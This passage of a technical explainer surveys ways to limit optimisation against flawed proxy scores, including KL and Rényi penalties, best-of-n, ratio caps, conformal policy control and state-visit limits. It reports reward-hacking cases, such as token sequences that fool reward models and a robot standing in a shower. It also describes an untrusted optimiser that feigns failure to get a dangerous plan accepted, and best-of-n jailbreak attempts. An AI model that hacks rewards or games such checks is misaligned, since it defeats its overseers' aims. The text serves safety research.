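"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. The earlier bound on outcomes still applies, so a policy with a divergence of 0.0045 nats will very rarely do anything the reference almost never does. But the bound doesn't limit how bad those rare outputs are. If the reference's hidden costs have a heavy tail, the same construction can make the average cost arbitrarily large. A ratio cap prevents this. For the power law above, a cap of 100 limits the average score to about 7, and it would do the same for a cost with that distribution.

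Kwa and colleagues don't expect every training run to fail this way, since the policies in the proof are only one of many families that score well. They think the failure is more likely under a fixed KL budget. Within that budget, a model can raise its score by writing better answers, by hacking more often, or by making each hack more extreme. Once the average score is high, making hacks more extreme is the most effective of the three, and the model can stay within the budget by letting the quality of its ordinary answers drop somewhat.

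### Light tails and real reward models

When scores have light tails under the reference, a small KL budget allows only a small rise in the average score. If the scores are normally distributed, the argument that Aouad and colleagues use for true rewards gives a maximum rise of √(2K) standard deviations for a budget of K nats. A budget of 0.0045 nats limits the rise to about 0.09 standard deviations, however the policy uses it.

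Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true value and an error, which are independent under the reference and both have light tails. If the true value has no upper bound, it rises without limit as β approaches zero. Because exp((value + error)/β) is the product of exp(value/β) and exp(error/β), the solution selects for value and error separately, and selecting for error does not reduce value. They state this result for light tails in general, but the argument needs tails thinner than exponential, because an exponential tail makes Z infinite once β is small enough.

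The weak assumption is that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example with only light tails, in which the true value follows a normal distribution and the score is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of the average, where the errors are large. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to outputs in that range whose errors happen to raise their scores, so selecting harder never takes the true value more than one standard deviation above the average.

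To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy gains a large reward with almost no divergence.

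These reward models therefore seem to have light tails, but Gao and colleagues still saw the true reward fall as training went on. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in such models depend on the true value, for example because features that fool a reward model also make an answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

A designer can also rule out heavy tails by limiting the score, as a pass-or-fail check does. But this changes the goal if the true values can be very large. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading AI, which would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if its score were capped.

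### Rényi penalties

Another remedy is to keep the score and change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives large ratios more weight. For α greater than 1, it is

D_α(π‖ρ) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln Σₐ π(a) (π(a)/ρ(a))^(α − 1)

At α = 2, Rényi divergence averages the ratio itself before taking the logarithm, so a huge ratio affects the result noticeably even on a rare output. The four policies in the power-law table have Rényi divergences of about 9, 18, 28 and 37 nats, rising from row to row even though their KL divergences fall.

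Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest average score for a given Rényi budget. Unless the budget is large enough to take only top-scoring outputs, the solution has a threshold score t. Outputs that score below t get zero probability, and for the rest

π\*(a) is proportional to ρ(a) × (s(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

With α = 2, an output's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold t. The factor is ten times as large for an output 100 points above t as for one 10 points above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would be e⁹⁰ times as large. As α increases, the exponent on the excess score approaches zero, so the factors for all outputs above the threshold become equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

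In the example of the honest answer and the exploit, a KL budget of 0.51 nats allows the exploit 13% of the time. The same budget at α = 2 allows it 2.7% of the time, and a ratio cap of e^0.51 allows it 0.17% of the time.

A fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy score can rise above the reference's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for scores whose chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. When θ is below 1, this includes heavy-tailed scores for which limiting the KL divergence does not limit the rise. The allowed rise grows roughly as the budget to the power 1/θ, so heavier tails allow a larger rise. The bound is loose for small budgets and stays above zero even when the budget is zero.

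Power laws fall more slowly than exp(−x^θ) for every θ, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A simpler bound covers them at α = 2, provided the score has finite variance under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score can rise by at most √(e^D − 1) standard deviations, where D is the budget. In the power-law example, a budget of 0.51 nats allows a rise of about 0.7 points.

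All these bounds limit the proxy score, not the true value. They stop a policy from getting an enormous score through a few extreme outputs, but a policy within the divergence limit can still favor mildly worse outputs that the proxy slightly overrates.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as a stand-in for true quality. Real reward models rarely have heavy tails on ordinary text, so they created heavy tails by raising the proxy scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of the outputs but makes extreme scores enormous. Measured quality rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but it usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10.

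They then tried an attack that produces extreme scores without any such transformation, by training a model to find sequences of tokens that a reward model rates very highly, even if they read as nonsense. Quality again declined under the KL penalty and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. The scores also had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty, so the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured in 2024 may not last once training exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

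The comparison favours the Rényi penalties in one respect. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of β = 1 throughout, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. The Rényi penalties were therefore larger for the same departure from the reference, and a KL penalty with a larger β might have prevented some of the collapse.

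## Enforcing the limit by sampling when the AI is used

A penalty during training changes the model, so a developer who later wants a stricter limit has to retrain it. The developer can instead leave the reference model unchanged, draw several outputs from it, and use the proxy score only to choose among them. The number of draws then limits how far the result can depart from the reference.

### Best-of-n

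Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy and uses the one with the highest proxy score. The purchasing company might sample 100 drafts from a model of its buyers and follow the one with the highest forecast saving.

This procedure automatically obeys a ratio cap of n. An output can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws. Each draw produces output a with probability ρ(a), so the chance that a appears is at most nρ(a). If one in a million drafts is a ruinous plan, the chance that the company follows one is at most 1 in 10,000 when n = 100, even if ruinous plans have the highest forecasts.

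Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Write F(a) for the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) for the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

π(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than a, and the second is the chance that they all score lower. The difference is the chance that a is the highest-scoring draw.

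Researchers often give the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.62 nats for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Suppose the reference tosses a fair coin and heads scores higher. Best-of-n almost always returns heads once n is large, and its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely appears twice among the draws, as with long texts. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at about 20 draws.

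The KL figure also greatly overstates the danger of best-of-n. A KL budget of 3.62 nats would, on its own, allow a 31% chance of ruin. Best-of-100 has the same divergence, but its ratio cap keeps the chance at or below 0.01%.

An attacker can also use best-of-n, by scoring outputs for how harmful they are. If a model complies with a forbidden request once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

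### Best-of-n compared with a quantilizer

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ratio cap as best-of-n but a higher average score. The table compares the two for the six purchasing plans, with n = 10.

| Plan | Forecast saving | Buyers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy no spare parts | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Pool orders with another firm | 8% | 2% | 20% | 18% |
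| Change the packaging supplier | 5% | 5% | 50% | 33% |
| Renegotiate freight | 3% | 13% | 30% | 38% |
| Order in larger batches | 2% | 30% | 0% | 11% |
| Renew the existing contracts | 1% | 50% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average forecast | | 1.9% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The chance of ruin is the same, but best-of-10 sometimes draws ten mediocre drafts and returns one of them. When n is large and outputs rarely repeat, best-of-n returns something outside the top 1/n of the reference policy's outputs about 37% of the time.

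Beirami and colleagues nevertheless favour best-of-n, because they compare the methods at equal KL divergence. They measure quality by win rate, or how often the chosen output scores higher than a fresh draw from the reference. At 3.62 nats, best-of-100 wins about 99.0% of the time and a quantilizer about 98.7%. But that quantilizer has a ratio cap of only 37, and one with a cap of 100 would win 99.5% of the time. So the quantilizer is better for preventing rare disasters, while best-of-n is slightly better for keeping the average divergence low.

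### More draws, more reward hacking

A ratio cap also limits how much ordinary scoring errors can grow. Suppose the proxy score's squared error averages ε² under the reference. Because squared error is never negative, it averages at most nε² under best-of-n, so the average error is at most ε√n. At n = 100, a score that is typically off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off by as much as 0.5 on average.

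Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that losses can grow at about this rate. They also tested best-of-n on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and n = 8,192. Compared with a single draw, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the weakest of four reward models and 13.1% higher with the strongest.

Errors in the proxy score can matter even when they are rare. In one experiment, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, best-of-n earned less true reward than a softer rule that picks among the n draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The softer rule earned roughly 10% more. Tuning λ requires a sample of true rewards. When the proxy always conflicted with the true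 reward, the best λ was zero, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy.

In best-of-n, a larger n gives more candidates to choose from but also loosens the cap. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, separate these effects by drawing N outputs, keeping the best N/M, and picking one of those at random. Each draw is output a with probability ρ(a), and the procedure then picks that draw with probability at most M/N. Summed over the N draws, the probability of returning a is at most Mρ(a), so the cap stays at M however large N is.

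This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, built from samples. A company that draws 10,000 drafts, keeps the best 100 and follows one of them at random has a cap of 100. Always following the best draft would raise the cap to 10,000. Sriraman and Block prove that with their method the loss from scoring errors depends on M and does not grow with N. But they also prove that ordinary best-of-n is close to optimal for the win rate if n is well chosen, and they expect it to remain more popular. Choosing n well requires knowing how often the score is wrong.

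### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the reference one at a time until one passes a test, which in the simplest version is a fixed threshold on the proxy score. If a fraction q of the reference's outputs meet the threshold, the accepted output has exactly the same distribution as a quantilizer's output, and the procedure needs 1/q draws on average. At q = 0.01 the average is 100 draws, but 37% of runs take more than 100 and 1% take more than 458.

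A fixed threshold can loosen the cap without anyone noticing. Suppose one draft in ten has a forecast saving of 4% in an ordinary quarter, but only one in 10,000 does in a cash crisis. The software will keep drawing until it finds one, and the cap for that quarter will be 10,000 instead of ten. Making the software stop after n drafts prevents this, because no plan can then become more than n times as likely, by the same argument as for best-of-n.

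A more general version can produce any policy π that obeys a ratio cap of 1/q:

1. Draw an output a from the reference policy.
2. Accept it with probability qπ(a)/ρ(a), which the cap keeps at or below 1.
3. If it fails, draw again.

The probability that a draw produces output a and is accepted is ρ(a) × qπ(a)/ρ(a) = qπ(a). The accepted outputs therefore follow π, and a fraction q of all draws are accepted, so each output again takes about 1/q draws.

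Sriraman and Block prove that no method limited to drawing outputs and scoring them can do much better in general. Matching a policy that makes good outputs M times as likely as the reference policy does can take roughly M draws. Making full use of a cap of ten could therefore take about ten drafts per plan, and a cap of a million could take about a million.

The policy that maximises a KL-penalised score can take many more draws to sample, because the largest ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's can grow exponentially as the penalty weight β falls. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, rejection sampling might need on the order of e²⁰ draws, or 485 million. Huang and colleagues use a different penalty, under which an output's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, as in the Rényi solution at α = 2. The number of draws then grows roughly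 in proportion to 1/β. In the mathematics test with the weakest reward model, this method raised accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% gain from best-of-n.

If the designer replaces each score with its percentile under the reference, best-of-n sampling with a random n can approximate the KL-penalised policy with little compute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that when n is one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution, this method comes within 0.007 nats of that policy at the same average score.

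### Choosing the cap from data

In all these methods, the designer chooses the cap. Conformal policy control, an algorithm by Prinster and colleagues, instead sets the cap from the safe policy's records. It uses a safe policy ρ and an optimised policy π that may come from any kind of training. Its name comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that give guarantees from a limited amount of data.

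For each trial limit β, the algorithm gives every action the weight min(π(a), βρ(a)), which clips the likelihood ratio π(a)/ρ(a) at β. It divides by the total weight, ψ, so the probabilities add up to 1. It then reweights the records to estimate this clipped policy's violation rate. As a safety margin, the estimate includes one imaginary violation with the largest weight any action could have. The algorithm raises β from a very small value until the estimate exceeds the user's target, and keeps the last value whose estimate did not. Rejection sampling then produces actions from the clipped policy.

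Suppose the buyers choose their usual supplier 90% of the time, a second supplier 9% and an unknown one 1%. An optimised AI would choose them 5%, 15% and 80% of the time. In 1,000 recorded orders, the usual supplier delivered late on 9 of 900, the second on 4 of 90, and unknown ones on 3 of 10. The table shows what the algorithm would calculate for four values of β.

| β | Usual | Second | Unknown | Actual ratio cap | Estimated late deliveries | With margin |
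|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 6.7 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20 | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| 80 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 80 | 24.7% | 30.3% |

With a target of 10%, the algorithm would accept β = 1 and reject β = 5, because the margin takes the estimate for β = 5 over the target. The table also shows that the actual cap on the ratio is β/ψ, not β, whenever the clipping has an effect, because dividing by ψ raises every probability. At β = 1, ψ is 0.15, so the AI can choose an unknown supplier 6.7 times as often as the buyers do.

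To place orders at β = 1, the software draws a choice from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability ρ(a)/π(a), or always if that ratio is above 1. It accepts 15% of these choices, so each order takes about seven draws. When β is very small, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient.

### What the guarantee covers

For violations that either happen or don't, Prinster and colleagues prove that

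expected violation rate ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

where α is the user's target and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With a target of 10% and an ε of 5%, the limit is 14.5%. The guarantee is therefore close to the target only if no single record has much influence on β.

The theorem assumes that the safe policy meets the target, that losses have an upper limit, and that each policy gives a nonzero probability to every action the others might take. It also assumes exact weights. In later rounds, the records come from several earlier policies, and computing exact weights requires a sum over every possible ordering of the data. The software approximates the weights instead, so the theorem no longer strictly applies.

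The guarantee holds on average over situations and over the records the company might have collected, so it doesn't apply to cash crises on their own. If crises become more frequent after the records end, Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating.

The first of three main experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, each split into separate claims. The method chose a confidence threshold and deleted the claims below it, aiming to keep the share of false claims among the rest at a target level. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below the target at every level tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment tests the calibration but not the limit on actions, because the method adjusts a threshold for deleting claims.

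The second experiment did limit a policy, which a learning algorithm used to choose training examples from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Some examples were forbidden, and without the limit the algorithm tended to choose these because they were the most uncertain. With a target of 20%, the method controlled the violation rate while prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors were lower than without the limit.

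In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, scored by artificial functions that imitate the design of biological molecules. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible, meaning that they broke the functions' rules. A moderate limit slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But the limits that helped still allowed more than 60% of proposals to be infeasible. That rate is reasonable for screening molecules on a computer, but far too high if each failure could be a disaster.

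### Disasters that are missing from the records

The imaginary violation in the safety margin keeps the algorithm's risk estimate above zero for harms that have never happened. Suppose none of the company's 1,000 records contains a ruin. With an actual ratio cap of ten, the reweighted records add up to about 1,000 and the imaginary ruin has a weight of ten, so the estimate is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The algorithm would need about ten million records without a ruin to accept that cap with a target of one in a million.

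With fewer records, the algorithm falls back on the safe policy. This is sensible, because an absence of ruin in the data doesn't show that ruin is impossible. But evidence that the safe policy itself meets the target still has to come from elsewhere.

Calibrating on a common harm doesn't protect against a rare one either. A cap of 20 that keeps late deliveries below the target could still allow ruin to become 20 times as likely as under the reference policy.

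### Getting a random output from an untrusted optimiser

Sampling from a trusted reference protects against a bad score, but a different problem arises when the system that writes the outputs is itself the threat. A very capable optimiser might find plans that pass the company's test and return one that also serves some aim of its own. A proposal published online in 2024 addresses this by leaving the optimiser very little choice.

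The company first sets a pass mark. It then picks a random hash function, a rule that gives every possible text an effectively random number from 0 to m − 1. It asks the optimiser for a plan that passes the test and has the number 0. Ordinary software can check both conditions.

Suppose 10¹² plans pass the test, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and m is 10¹¹. Each dangerous plan has a 1/m chance of getting the number 0 and remaining available, so the chance that any of them does is at most 1,000/10¹¹, or one in 100 million. About ten passing plans remain, and the optimiser must return one of them. Whatever its aims, its probability of returning any given plan is at most 1/m. A random choice among all 10¹² passing plans would return that plan with probability 1/10¹², so the method imposes a ratio cap of about ten relative to that random choice.

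In practice, m is hard to set because nobody knows how many plans pass or how many of those are dangerous. If m is too large, there may be no plan that qualifies, and the company will be tempted to lower m and ask again. An optimiser could exploit this by pretending to find nothing until m is low enough for a dangerous plan to qualify. Comparing several optimisers might expose the pretence, unless they all do the same.

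A more basic objection is that the reference here is a random passing plan that isn't based on human habits, so the method is safe only if nearly all passing plans are safe. One critic argues that for complicated goals most of them are not, because security takes deliberate work and a random plan will lack it. In the critic's example, an optimiser's plan for curing cancer involves many computers and databases. Nothing in the plan looks suspicious, but it leaves a default password unchanged, and within hours outsiders have copied the optimiser and removed its safeguards. Another reader doubts that dangerous plans are rare for any goal ambitious enough to change the course of history, because most plans for such a goal involve technology that could be used to take over the world.

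The proposal's author accepts the limitation. He replies that the method suits only goals that most good-enough plans achieve without dangerous steps, and that he sees the same restriction in every approach based on milder optimisation. He still thinks removing the hostile choice is valuable, because accidents and human hackers are easier to guard against than a superintelligent adversary.

The critic answers that even one hostile choice could be enough, if the optimiser used it to pick a database that is insecure by default. A third participant points out that the optimiser can't choose the database freely. If the hash leaves two plans, the optimiser can only choose between those two complete, randomly selected plans, and both may use the same database.

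Sampling is best suited to tasks where a computer can check the result and a harmful answer would have to be specially constructed. The author agrees that it is feasible for mathematical proofs. He also suggests software, because programs with a back door that relies on an obscure bug in another program should be very rare among all the programs that do the job.

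## Limits over long sequences of actions

The bounds so far treat everything the AI does as one choice. But an AI agent that runs a company's purchasing makes thousands of choices, and a limit that is strict for each one can still leave the whole sequence almost unconstrained.

Suppose an AI decides each week whether to pay a company's suppliers or make them wait another week. The company's buyers would make them wait with probability 1/2, whatever happened the week before. If the suppliers wait 20 weeks in a row, they stop delivering and the company fails. The chance that the buyers would make them wait 20 weeks in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A ratio cap of 2 per week lets the AI make them wait every time, because twice the buyers' probability is 1. If the forecast counts unpaid bills as savings, the AI will make the suppliers wait every week, and the company is certain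 to fail even though the AI obeys the cap each week.

If a policy can make each action at most c times as likely as the reference policy does, it can make a sequence of n actions up to cⁿ times as likely. With a cap of 2, that is a factor of about a million after 20 steps. KL budgets add up instead of multiplying, but the result is similar. A budget of 0.5 nats a week comes to 10 nats over 20 weeks, which is enough to allow a 76% chance of a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy.

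Making suppliers wait is ordinary in any one week. But the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the buyers might almost never carry out a plan even if every step in it is ordinary.

Real buyers would probably grow more careful as the bills piled up. If they made suppliers wait only 1% of the time after ten late weeks, a cap of 2 would limit the AI to 2% from then on, and its chance of reaching 20 weeks would be negligible. The reference policy should therefore take the whole history into account, because one based only on the current week wouldn't reflect the buyers' growing caution.

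### Limiting whole plans or the running total

One remedy is to apply the cap to the whole 20 weeks as a single action. With a cap of 100, the AI can take any particular course of action at most 100 times as often as the buyers would, so its chance of ruining the company is about one in 10,000.

Selecting whole plans by sampling takes many attempts. A company can discard 99 drafts of a plan, but it can't repeat the same 20 weeks 100 times, so it needs a simulator that predicts how suppliers and customers will respond. Carey avoided simulation by ranking recordings of whole games and training networks to imitate the best ones. But his networks chose each move separately, so they could in principle combine moves from different recordings into a game that nobody had played.

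Software can also keep a running product, multiplying it after each action by the action's probability under the AI's policy divided by its probability under the reference. The AI may depart from the reference in any way that ensures the product never exceeds 100. This gives the same protection as a cap of 100 on whole plans and requires only the probabilities of individual actions.

Both methods greatly restrict what the AI can do. The total doubles each week that the AI is certain to do something the buyers do half the time. After six such weeks the total is 64, and the AI must act almost exactly as the buyers would for the remaining 14 weeks. Spreading the allowance evenly gives a cap of 1.26 per week, or 1.005 per step for a task with 1,000 steps. The AI also has to decide when to use its allowance without knowing what is coming, so it may have none left if a crisis arrives in week 15.

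### When the choices are independent

Taylor considered a case in which the factor doesn't compound. The agent makes a series of separate choices, the hidden harm from each depends only on that choice, and the total harm is the sum. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q each time then causes at most 1/q times the reference's expected harm in every round, and so at most 1/q times its expected total harm, however many rounds there are.

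For instance, the AI might place 20 unrelated orders, each with a one-in-20-million chance of ruining the company when a buyer places it. The buyers' total risk is about one in a million. With a cap of 2 on each order, the AI's total risk is at most about two in a million, whereas ruin was certain with the late payments. Both examples have the same number of steps and the same caps, but the risks differ because one bad order can ruin the company by itself, while a late payment does so only in combination with 19 others.

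### Limiting how often the AI reaches each state

Most tasks fall between these extremes, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. The standard model of such tasks is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a score for each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An online proposal called quantilal control extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

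Let v(s) be the share of time the AI spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let w(s) be the same share under the reference policy. An adversary attaches a hidden penalty to each state. The penalties can't be negative, and their average under the reference can be at most k. As with single actions, the adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio v(s)/w(s). The AI can therefore guarantee

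Σₛ v(s) × score(s) − k × maxₛ v(s)/w(s)

and it should choose the policy that makes this as large as possible. It can reach any state by an unusual route, as long as it doesn't spend far more time there than the reference does.

Suppose the company's accounts have three states: up to date, one week late, and two or more weeks late. Paying brings them up to date, and waiting makes them a week later. The forecast includes $100 of savings for each week in the second state and $200 for each week in the third. The buyers now wait only one week in ten, and their hidden costs average at most $5 a week. The table gives long-run averages for four policies.

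| Policy | Up to date | One week late | Two or more | Largest visit ratio | Forecast saving | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyers | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 | $11 | $6 |
| Waiting twice as often as the buyers | 80% | 16% | 4% | 4 | $24 | $4 |
| Quantilal control | 47% | 47% | 5% | 5.3 | $58 | $32 |
| Always waiting | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 | $200 | −$300 |

The second policy obeys a cap of 2 at every step, but it reaches the most dangerous state four times as often as the buyers do and guarantees less than they do. When the accounts are up to date, the quantilal policy always waits, which is ten times as often as the buyers do. A per-step cap of 2 would forbid this, but one more week of waiting is fairly safe at that point. When the accounts are one week late, the policy pays eight times in nine, and when they are later than that, it always pays.

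An ordinary quantilizer that could pick states freely would never choose up-to-date accounts. It would make them one week late 90% of the time and later than that 10% of the time. No policy can do this, because accounts that are one week late either get paid or become two weeks late. Quantilal control therefore can't simply rank the states and keep the top fraction.

The proposal includes an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description, so in this sense quantilal control is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The algorithm finds the adversary's best penalties by linear programming, a standard method for problems whose constraints are weighted sums. It then builds the policy by raising the minimum probability of one action at a time, as far as possible without lowering the guaranteed value. If each step counts for less than the one before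 by a constant factor, some best policy depends only on the current state, so the AI needs no memory. Unlike an ordinary optimiser's best policy, this policy may have to choose actions at random.

These results assume that the AI knows every transition probability and how often the reference policy visits each state. A polynomial in the number of states can also be enormous, since 50 yes-or-no facts about a company give about 10¹⁵ states. The description of each state must also include whatever makes it dangerous. If it left out how late the accounts were, one week late and 20 weeks late would count as the same state, and the limit would not prevent ruin.

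### Choosing at random among good states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* applies a similar idea to rewards that are wrong in a few states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An ordinary learning agent would stay in the shower. A quantilising agent visits every state, then stays in one picked at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold t. This agent's reference is a uniform choice among states, not human behaviour.

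Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1, assuming that the agent can reach any state and remain there. They also assume that good states are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − t of all states pass any threshold t. If a fraction f of the states have false rewards, the chance of picking one of these is at most f/(1 − t), and the average true reward is at least

t × (1 − f/(1 − t))

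If a fraction f of states have a false reward, the best threshold is 1 − √f, which guarantees the agent an average reward of at least (1 − √f)². For example, if one state in 1,000 has a false reward, the agent should set its threshold at about 0.97, and it will earn at least about 0.94 on average.

The agent has to randomise over states, not actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the shower. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the shower, while one that picks at random between the two states ends up there half the time. Picking at random among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because those policies may all lead to the shower by different routes.

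Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a general version for tasks in which the agent can't stay in one place. It assembles policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states and is more likely to choose a policy whose rewards come from many states. This version is impractical because the agent must first evaluate every policy that picks actions by state alone. Its guarantee is also weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

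They tested the simpler idea in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but actually gave 0. The gridworld also had one, two or four goal tiles, which gave 0.9 each, and empty tiles, which gave 0.1 each. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs for the quantilising agent and for two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The softmax version picks actions at random but favours those with higher values.

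| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilising agent did better in every case, though its results varied widely between runs. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid and a guaranteed average of 0.64, but with one goal tile the agent received only 0.05. The guarantee doesn't apply here because most tiles gave 0.1, so good states were rare. Even so, choosing between the goal tile and the corrupt tile with equal probability would have yielded about 0.45.

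### Limiting visits during training

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned a limit on visits into a training penalty for larger problems. It starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy score because it correlates with what they want in the situations they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But when an algorithm trained a few self-driving cars to raise the average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

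Let r be the correlation between the proxy score and the true reward over the states that the reference policy visits. Let G be the AI's gain in average proxy score over the reference, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where the gain in true reward is also in standard deviations and χ² = Σₛ v(s) × (v(s)/w(s) − 1). This is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the visit ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it grows quickly if the AI often visits states that the reference rarely does. The formula requires that the AI never visit a state the reference never visits.

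The proof splits the proxy score into an error and a part that follows the true reward. Under the reference policy, the error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing how often the AI visits each state can raise the average error by at most √χ² times that standard deviation, so any further gain in proxy score must come from the true reward.

In the late-payments example, the quantilal policy raises the forecast saving by 1.37 standard deviations, and its χ² is about 2. If the correlation is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.64 standard deviations. Always waiting raises the forecast saving by 5.5 standard deviations, but its χ² is 99, so the formula doesn't rule out a fall in true reward.

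Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee. In their counterexample, the reference policy occasionally takes an action that leads permanently from a good state to a bad one with a higher proxy score. Suppose it takes this action 1% of the time, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before. Doubling the probability to 2% adds a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. Yet the good state's share of the agent's weighted time in the two states falls from a half to about a third.

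A similar effect occurred in a simulator of patients with diabetes. An AI that was scored partly on the cost of insulin gave slightly smaller doses than the reference policy. Each dose looked normal, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

The next table shows the median true reward in four simulated tasks, each with its own units. For each kind of limit, it gives the best result among the versions tested. The last task is a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants appear watered.

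| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy score, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Limit on visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Limits on actions prevented the worst reward hacking in all four tasks but gave almost no improvement over the reference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Limits on visits improved on the reference in every task, and for glucose they did nearly as well as training on the true reward. Both methods look better here than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a real designer couldn't do.

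The two kinds of limit are identical for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the whole answer is its only action. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 compared with 16.81. The reference policy scored 16.37. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of limit to differ once developers trained models on long conversations and tasks that use tools, as they now do.

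A penalty on visits is harder to compute than one on actions because the visit ratios cannot be read directly from the two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated these ratios by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the AI's visits from the reference's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the discriminator had received too little training, so some of the policies still visited states that the reference never did. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits.

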